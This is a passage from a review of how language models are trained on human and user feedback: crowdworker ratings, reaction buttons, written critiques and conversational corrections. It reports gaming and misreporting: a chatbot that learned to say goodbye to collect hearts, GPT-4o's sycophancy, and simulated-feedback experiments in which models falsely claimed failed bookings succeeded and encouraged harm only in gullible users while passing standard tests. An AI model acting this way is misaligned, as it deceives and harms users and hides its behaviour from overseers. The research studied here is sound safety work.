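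The drug example assumes that many labellers miss factual errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One group rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while another looked for ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of material in the user's request lowered it much less.

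The crowdworkers also had trouble judging an answer's factual accuracy separately from its other qualities. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Such answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them, perhaps because a bad first impression coloured their other judgements.

### Confident wording and missed errors

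In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the models' answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then examined a sample themselves.

| Style of the answers | Crowdworkers reported factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
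|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When answers were worded assertively, the crowdworkers reported about half as many factual errors as usual, although the researchers found slightly more than usual. When answers were cautious, the crowdworkers reported more errors and the researchers found fewer, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language didn't significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, but it made answers seem less repetitive than they were.

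The researchers' figures are less certain than the table suggests, because they checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five styles, and acknowledge that their own labels may be biased. Still, these limits don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The missed errors were also not all hard to look up. Crowdworkers missed most cases in which an answer misrepresented the user's own text. They reported this problem in 5.0% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

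Ratings of quality rose with ratings of assertiveness (correlation 0.68), so a model trained on such judgements could learn to sound more certain without becoming more accurate. The evidence that this happens is weaker. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, well-motivated labellers and collecting several opinions on each answer. OpenAI had trained its labellers but seldom collected more than one opinion on an answer.

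### Marking the errors

Another remedy is to ask labellers for more than a choice between answers. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers mark which part of an answer was wrong and what kind of error it contained. The three kinds were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that the supplied reference passages contradicted or didn't support; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind.

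The paper illustrates the difference with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence says wrongly that it takes longer, and the second says correctly that the boiling point is lower. A reward model trained on choices gives the whole answer one score, −0.35. The three new models score relevance, accuracy and completeness separately. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, the second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. The policy therefore gets the penalty at the sentence that contains the mistake.

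Marking one answer took workers about six minutes per question, about as long as comparing four. The reward model for completeness was right 71% of the time when predicting which of two answers people would judge more complete. The model trained on overall choices predicted those choices correctly only 57% of the time, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the vagueness of an overall judgement on a long answer.

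The benefit to the finished chatbot was less clear. It made fewer factual errors and left out less information than one trained on overall choices. But when workers compared the two on overall quality for 200 questions, they preferred the new chatbot on 61 (30.5%) and the other on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance could produce that difference. Training on overall choices had also reduced factual errors considerably in this test, where the workers could check answers against the reference passages.

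When workers mark errors, they give part of the reason for a choice, but not how much each error matters. The researchers had to decide that themselves by giving each reward model a weight. When they cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became nearly 50% longer and more complete, but included more irrelevant material. When they removed the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the reference passages. The researchers also had to choose the three categories in advance, and another task would need different ones. A worker who found an answer accurate, relevant and complete but condescending would have had no category for that complaint.

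## Users pressing reaction buttons

A user who finds a chatbot's answer condescending can press a thumbs-down without choosing a category of error. This takes a second and costs the developer nothing. The rating also comes from the person who asked the question, whereas OpenAI's labellers had to guess what its customers wanted. But the developer learns only that the user liked or disliked something about the answer, and most users never press either button.

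*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one such reaction to train a chatbot, and what happened when it tested the results on users. Meta AI users can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

### Training a model to predict hearts

Meta's researchers chose the heart partly because it predicted whether new users would stay. They checked who was still active in the second week, adjusting for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't establish that earning more hearts would keep more users, because someone who already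 likes the chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

The researchers then built a dataset of 1 million answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. An answer with a heart got the label 1, and an answer without one got 0. A random sample of that size would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share to 10%, or 100,000. On this data they trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 language model that outputs one number, $p$, the probability that an answer will get a heart. The loss for an answer with label $y$ is

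$$-\bigl[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

When the model predicts a 10% chance that an answer will get a heart, the loss is 2.30 if the user sends one and 0.11 if not. Over many similar answers, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance $p$ equals the share that got hearts. The result is a reward model like the one OpenAI trained on rankings, but it learns from single answers instead of pairs.

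### Why a missing heart is not a negative judgement

About 999 answers in 1,000 get no heart, and most of them can't be failures, but labeling them 0 treats all silence as disapproval. People leave no heart when they dislike an answer, but also when they ask for a tax deadline, read the correct date and close the app, or when they don't know that holding a finger on the answer brings up the reaction menu.

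The model can still learn from differences in how often answers get hearts. In an invented example, two in 1,000 cheerful answers get a heart, compared with one in 1,000 plain ones. Nearly every cheerful answer has the label 0, yet the model can learn that hearts are twice as common among them. This is useful if the answers differ only in tone. However, Meta's users mostly send hearts in certain kinds of conversation, such as when they discuss personal writing or treat the chatbot as a friend, and often as they say goodbye. A higher rate may therefore reflect the topic or the moment and have little to do with the quality of the answer. A labeller's preference pair avoids this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt.

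Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of preference pairs, randomly kept one answer from each, and marked it 1 if the labeller had preferred it and 0 if not. The model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but less relevant to hearts, because every 0 in the test stood for an answer someone had read and rejected.

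The heart model predicted hearts well, with an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations. The researchers also had it score answers from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between a version's average score and the change in its rate of hearts was 0.95, based on past A/B tests in which Meta had randomly given users different versions and compared their behaviour. None of the ten versions had trained on hearts directly.

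### Adding hearts to the reward

Next the researchers trained a larger Llama 3 model on three rewards. The helpfulness reward, which came from annotators' preference pairs, had a weight of 0.7, and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3. They trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. As at OpenAI, a penalty limited how far each version could drift from the original model. Meta then ran an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts.

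| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in users' rate of hearts | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% gain means about 1,280 per million answers instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

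Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. The larger loss, a difference of 0.25, corresponds to a labeller choosing the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the smaller, a difference of 0.07, to about 52%.

Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. The researchers had noticed that the heart model gave low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering such examples out of the training data made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward, which seems to have compensated only partly, given the rise in violations.

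### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The chatbot's tone changed most. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The version with the highest heart weight also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users often send a heart when they leave, but a chatbot can say goodbye at any time. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot repeatedly wished them well and said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

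This is reward hacking, even though the heart model was still predicting hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, roughly in line with the increase in hearts that users actually sent. But a conversation with more hearts was not necessarily a better one. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer's helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two together, but they leave this for later work. They also found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

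### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is harder to notice and count than goodbyes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

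*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been holding it in check. The company added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

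One reward can weaken the effect of another, even if the other is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward is added with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores higher, 1.06 to 0.87. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.12, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

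OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published just after the rollback, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement gives the weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups was likely to do well. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable test results,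 despite the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI first changed the standing instructions in ChatGPT's prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give staff impressions more weight. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good, and that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In the shorter statement, it said it would revise how it collected and used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

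### Do people prefer flattery?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

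Participants who got the sycophantic replies felt more certain that they were right. Their average willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the live conversations. Yet they rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Whether participants were told that an AI or a person had written the reply made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

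Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 widely used models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

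Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The researchers mainly measured what participants said they would do, but also analysed participants' letters to the other person in the dispute. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of cases after critical replies and 50% after sycophantic ones. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings. They show that a developer who rewards high ratings would often be rewarding sycophancy, but not how much any company's training has rewarded it.

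In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to flag conversations in which Claude might distort the user's view of reality, or make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

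The ratings depended on whether users had noticed any harm. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. When they had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't fit their own values, their ratings were well below average, and they often expressed regret in the conversation. Users can give a thumbs-down for a mistake only if they discover it before rating the answer. Sharma and colleagues caution that people who leave ratings may not be typical, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

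They also checked whether a reward model used in training assistants would pass this preference on. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, Claude wrote 32 answers, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Picking answers this way barely changed the share that were harmful. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, didn't favour harmful ones as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to filter them out.

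### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns if developers repeatedly train it on such ratings. Doing this with real people could have harmed them, so other language models played the users and rated the answers. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. They trained it with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from separate positive and negative ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of answers. After each round of training, they repeated the process with the new model and more simulated users.

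In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. They tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the failure. So the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug abuse. The other 98% rewarded good advice. Each conversation included some background on the user, and in the main experiment the 2% had traits that suggested they were gullible. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. It still did so when the background didn't mention gullibility.

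When users rate their own conversations, the model's input includes messages from the person giving the rating, so the model can learn to give different people different answers. A model trained on paid labellers' rankings usually has no information about who will judge an answer, so it can learn only what pleases labellers in general.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the resulting model no longer lied about success but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

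Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. In the therapy setting with 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding the safety data improved scores on these tests, but the harmful behaviour remained. A company that relied on such tests could therefore release the model believing it had solved the problem.

The researchers designed the experiment's simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what training on such feedback can do but not how common it is among real users. Some real users may also give misleading feedback deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that malicious feedback can corrupt a model that everyone shares.

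### Keeping the signal

The buttons still have some use despite these problems. Reactions come from people with real questions, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share those people's priorities. Even while explaining its failed update, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user may be rewarding flattery.

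A developer can also use reactions to check a model without training on them. Han and colleagues recommend running their heart model before each release to catch versions that users will like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A check based on users' reactions can catch only versions that users like less, so it would probably have missed OpenAI's sycophantic update, which had done well with users.

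Developers have since said that they want to measure satisfaction over longer periods. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It is unclear from this statement whether thumbs ratings still serve as a reward. According to The Decoder, the company's real test is whether people return to ChatGPT and feel that they are making progress. Meta's researchers also propose training on signals such as retention and trust.

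Waiting longer gives users time to discover a false booking or regret a message, but it helps less when they never notice the harm. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the sycophantic source more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. A developer who replaced thumbs-ups with return visits or trust as a measure of success could therefore reward the same flattery.

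## People asked to write down what is wrong

A developer who sees only a thumbs-down has to guess what the user disliked, so it helps to ask for a written explanation. A user who finds an answer condescending, for example, can write "this talks down to me". In recent methods, a language model usually turns such comments into training examples or a reward.

Developers who ask for criticism can also decide what it should cover and how long it should be. This makes the criticism easier to process than complaints users make during a conversation.

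### Criticise, revise, retrain

An early method is imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 wrote the summaries. The researchers recruited 31 annotators through the data company Surge AI and asked them to describe the most important shortcoming of each summary in their own words.

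In an invented example, someone posts that their flatmate has stopped paying rent and asks readers what to do. The summary mentions the unpaid rent, and an annotator writes, "This leaves out that the writer wants advice." The model receives the post, the summary and the criticism, and writes five revisions. It then answers a yes-or-no question about whether each revision is an improvement that uses the criticism. The researchers worded this question in five ways and kept the revision with the highest average probability of "yes". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the posts and the chosen revisions.

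The criticism affects the model only through the revision, which is used as the correct output in ordinary supervised learning. The fine-tuning data does not include the criticism itself.

The researchers collected 5,000 criticisms for training, of which 77% were about missing information, 16% about accuracy and 5% about coherence. For each post, the same annotator also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal one. The researchers could then train GPT-3 on different material for the same posts and have evaluators compare the results with human-written summaries.

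| GPT-3 fine-tuned on | Evaluators preferred its summary to the human one |
|---|---|
| The original summaries, unrevised | 27.3% |
| The annotators' ideal summaries | 28.9% |
| Revisions based on criticism | 31.3% |

Training on revisions seemed to work better than training on human-written summaries, even though the human summaries were higher quality. However, each figure in that comparison has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and in a second evaluation the two methods were almost level, at 36.0% and 35.4%. The amount of feedback also mattered, since with only 100 criticisms, training on the revisions did no better than training on the unrevised summaries.

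Scheurer and colleagues also measured how much the criticism contributed to the revisions. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original summary 59% of the time when the model revised without criticism, 64% when it had criticism, and 69% when the selection step was added. But the model often failed to act on the criticism. Only 57% of the selected revisions fixed the main problem the annotator had named, compared with 31% of those written without criticism. If the training data was similar, more than four in ten of the outputs used as correct examples still had that problem.

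The selection step was also weak. Evaluators preferred the model's selected revision to a random one 56% of the time. The longest revision would have beaten a random one 65% of the time, probably because most complaints were about missing information.

Current models would probably follow criticism more reliably. In a simpler test, the researchers told models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%, so models of that period were only just gaining this ability.

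### Learning which responses earn which comments

ILF discards the original summary once the model has revised it. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead keep every response, good or bad, with the comment it received. They call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to produce a response from an instruction. Here it learns to produce a response from a comment on that response, followed by the instruction. For example, it learns what incoherent and incomplete code looks like from bad code labelled "incoherent and incomplete". When someone later uses the model, the input begins with praise, such as "correct and clear", and the model produces the kind of response that would receive that praise.

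In the ideal case, the probability of a response $y$ to an instruction $x$, given a comment $c$, is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $P(c \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a reviewer would write comment $c$ about that response. As an invented example, suppose the original model writes concise, correct code 10% of the time, correct but long-winded code 50% of the time, and wrong code 40% of the time. A reviewer would comment "correct and concise" on 80% of the concise, correct responses, 5% of the long-winded ones and none of the wrong ones. Multiplying the two probabilities for each kind of response gives 0.08, 0.025 and 0. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a model that, when asked for "correct and concise" code, writes it 76% of the time and long-winded code 24% of the time.

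Purely positive comments may be rare in the data, especially for hard tasks, but Luo and colleagues expect the model to combine what it has learned from mixed ones. A model trained on some responses described as "correct but wordy" and others as "short but wrong" may be able to write one that is correct and short, just as an image generator can draw a surfing banana although no training picture showed one.

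A second stage of training checks whether the responses the model writes to earn praise actually earn it. A reviewer comments on these responses, and training continues on the new pairs of responses and comments. If a response meant to earn "correct and clear" gets "correct but hard to follow", the model learns to associate it with the comment it received.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments in the experiments rather than people, because human feedback is costly and hard to standardise. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours responses scoring above the average for the same question, reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano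 reviews. On three general reasoning tests, the feedback-conditional policy reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used scores.

The model had learned to give answers that fit the comment in its input. On one of the mathematics tests, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when the input began with praise and 17.1% when the input began with harsh criticism. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74% of the model's responses contained code, compared with 23% with the praise.

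The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from sentences about as well as from scores, but not that the extra detail in the sentences made it more accurate. Luo and colleagues used scores, answer-checking and filtering to prepare their data, although they present the method as needing none of them. They dropped questions on which the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect, picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

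GPT-5-nano also wrote comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." In a smaller comparison, training on these gave 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. This is encouraging for feedback from lay users, but GPT-5-nano may have imitated users' wording without making their mistakes. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments missed many factual errors in confidently worded answers. If real users called such answers "correct and clear", a model trained on their comments would learn to give confident answers with factual errors when asked for correct and clear ones.

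Comments about length caused trouble even when they were accurate. When the model was asked for concise responses, it wrote shorter ones, received approving comments, and then wrote still shorter ones, until training became unstable. The researchers fixed this by removing comments about length, even though "too long" is an ordinary thing for a user to write.

### No emojis in emails to my boss

The criticisms so far were observation-level feedback, each about one response. People also write domain-level feedback, which applies to many responses, and they seldom say where it stops applying. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." After the update, the model should leave emojis out of those emails and otherwise behave as before, including in texts to the user's friends.

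A practitioner might generate a few hundred emails to bosses, pair each with an emoji-free version, and train the model to prefer the second. But a model that stopped using emojis everywhere would fit this data perfectly, because no example shows where emojis are still appropriate. Stephan and colleagues call this failure overgeneralisation. Their remedy, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), adds examples where the model's behaviour should stay the same.

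GPT-4 first lists categories of request in which the remark might matter, then writes two sets of prompts for each category. In-scope prompts are requests to which the remark applies. Near-scope prompts look similar, but the remark doesn't apply to them. The researchers add unrelated, out-of-scope prompts from a public dataset. For the emoji remark, the training data might look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model learns |
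|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Email my boss that the report will be late" | To prefer a revised email without emojis to its original one |
| Near-scope | "Email my team about a birthday lunch for our boss" | To keep its original response |
| Out-of-scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | To keep its original response |

The model being trained writes the original responses, and also the revisions, after receiving the remark. The user writes one sentence, and software produces the rest, including 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope examples for each remark. The loss has a term for each kind of prompt:

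$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in-scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out-of-scope}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near-scope})$$

The DPO term is the preference loss that developers also use on labellers' choices. The other two terms are ordinary fine-tuning losses on the model's original responses. The multipliers set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The researchers found that both multipliers had to be above zero, but that raising $\lambda_2$ beyond 0.1 made the model much less likely to follow the remark even where it applied.

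C3PO was tested on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, using 100 remarks one at a time. The first score below measures how much better the model follows the remark than it did before, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, with 0 meaning no change.

| Method | Follows the remark where it applies | Changes behaviour where it doesn't |
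|---|---|---|
| Remark placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the remark applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised responses | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO followed the remark somewhat less well than a model with the remark in its prompt, but its behaviour changed far less where the remark didn't apply. The paper's abstract reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralisation, but the average scores fall from 0.50 to 0.15, a drop of 0.35, or 70%.

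These scores depend heavily on GPT-4. It wrote half of the 100 remarks (the researchers wrote the rest), generated the in-scope and near-scope test prompts by the same procedure as the training prompts, and judged most of the responses. The results therefore show that the model learned GPT-4's interpretation of where each remark applies, which may differ from the user's. A remark about emails to "my boss", for example, doesn't specify whether it also covers the boss's boss, a text message to the boss, or an email to a colleague with the boss copied in. C3PO resolves these cases without the user's input.

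A remark about "my boss" also shouldn't change the model for everyone else. The researchers stored each update as a small set of additional parameters, which a company could in principle load for only one user. When they added together the parameters for two remarks, in ten different pairings, the combined model followed both about as well as separate models had. They did not test larger combinations, though a user who has corrected a chatbot for a year may have made dozens of remarks, some of them contradictory.

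### Too widely or too narrowly

Putting the remark in the prompt avoids training, and models have become much better at following prompts since 2024, but they still apply remarks too widely. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave recent models a list of a user's preferences and a request to which some of them didn't apply. When Google's Gemma-4-31B only had to identify which preferences to set aside, it identified 99% of them correctly on one benchmark. When it had to write the response instead, an LLM judge rated how strongly it reflected those same preferences at an average of 9.44 out of 10, where lower is better.

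Jang and colleagues traced the problem to the step where a model decides whether to apply a preference. Adding an instruction to write an answer afterwards made the models more inclined to apply preferences, although they could still tell relevant preferences from irrelevant ones about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "apply" reduced the problem without changing the model's parameters. The finding lends some support to C3PO's design, in which GPT-4 determines where a remark applies as a separate task, before the model learns how to respond.

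Models can also apply a remark too narrowly. Someone who doesn't want emojis in emails to the boss probably doesn't want them in a letter to a judge either, for the same reason. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models would extend a stated preference to similar new situations, and found that they often didn't unless the prompt included a reminder. C3PO could make this worse, because if GPT-4 puts the letter to the judge among the near-scope prompts, the model learns to keep using emojis there. A better update would need the user's reason, which a short remark often omits.

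### The price of a sentence

Written feedback can distinguish problems that a score merges. Luo and colleagues point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8, although the two responses need different repairs. One drawback is that written feedback takes longer to give. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators needed 61.5 seconds on average to compare two summaries and 182.5 seconds to write a criticism. Writing an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds, so criticising a short text may save little time over writing a better one. Criticising a long report or a large program would presumably save much more.

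The comparisons also improved the summaries more than the criticisms did. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons and had it pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model. Evaluators preferred its picks to human-written summaries 45.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model trained on revisions. The contest was uneven, because writing 64 summaries takes far more computation than writing one. When the model trained on revisions wrote the 64 summaries and the reward model picked from them, the figure rose to 50.8%, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback taught different things.

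The evidence for written feedback is better when the feedback trains the reward model itself. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, a task with no answer key. An expert scored each story and wrote a detailed assessment of it. The researchers then trained a reward model to reproduce the assessments, used it to train the story-writing model, and collected new assessments at intervals as the stories changed. This achieved about 80% of the improvement that came from having the expert score every story, with up to 20 times fewer assessments. Reward hacking began sooner when they trained the reward model on the scores alone.

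The "expert" was another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote out its reasoning at length before each score, whereas a novelist paid to read stories might write two lines. Although the method needed fewer assessments, it still needed thousands, more than most human experts would have time to write.

A reward model can pick the better answer for a bad reason, such as its length. Critiques written by people give developers a way to penalise this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained reward models to write a critique before judging which answer is better. It rewarded them both for reaching the right verdict and for making the same main arguments as a human critic. These models consistently outperformed models rewarded only for the verdict.

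All of these methods assume that the criticism is worth following. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. A domain expert's mistaken comment could then turn a correct answer into a false one, and fine-tuning would train the model to give the false one. A misread comment does similar damage. ILF uses a language model to check whether a revision addresses the comment, and C3PO uses GPT-4 to determine where the comment applies. Neither method has a step where the person who wrote the comment sees the result and can correct a misreading.

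## Users replying to an answer in conversation

A person who corrects a chatbot during a conversation can see whether the correction worked. If the model misreads "make it more formal", the user can say so in the next message. The developer doesn't need to pay an annotator or design a form, because users write these replies to get the answer they came for. But the developer has no control over what users write. A single reply may contain a correction, a new request and a change of mind, with no labels to separate them.

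### How often replies carry feedback

Much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing what they typed. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
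|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same task, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt at the same task, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

More than a quarter of messages contained feedback, whereas Meta AI's users put a heart on about one answer in a thousand. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share of messages containing feedback rose to 83.15%. Feedback messages were short, averaging 272 characters compared with 725 for a first request.

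The feedback category is broad, however. One user had asked for a 2,000-word essay and complained, "i said 2000 + word". Another asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then how that world's social classes see it, which looks more like the next question than a complaint. GPT-4o had little chance of telling the difference, because its instructions included the user's first request and the later message but not the chatbot's answer.

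Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every reply in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. Some of the conversations came from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS, a collection in which many users were testing and comparing chatbots. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found only 36% of the messages the researchers had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A developer who uses software like this to build a training set will miss much of the feedback and include many messages that contain none.

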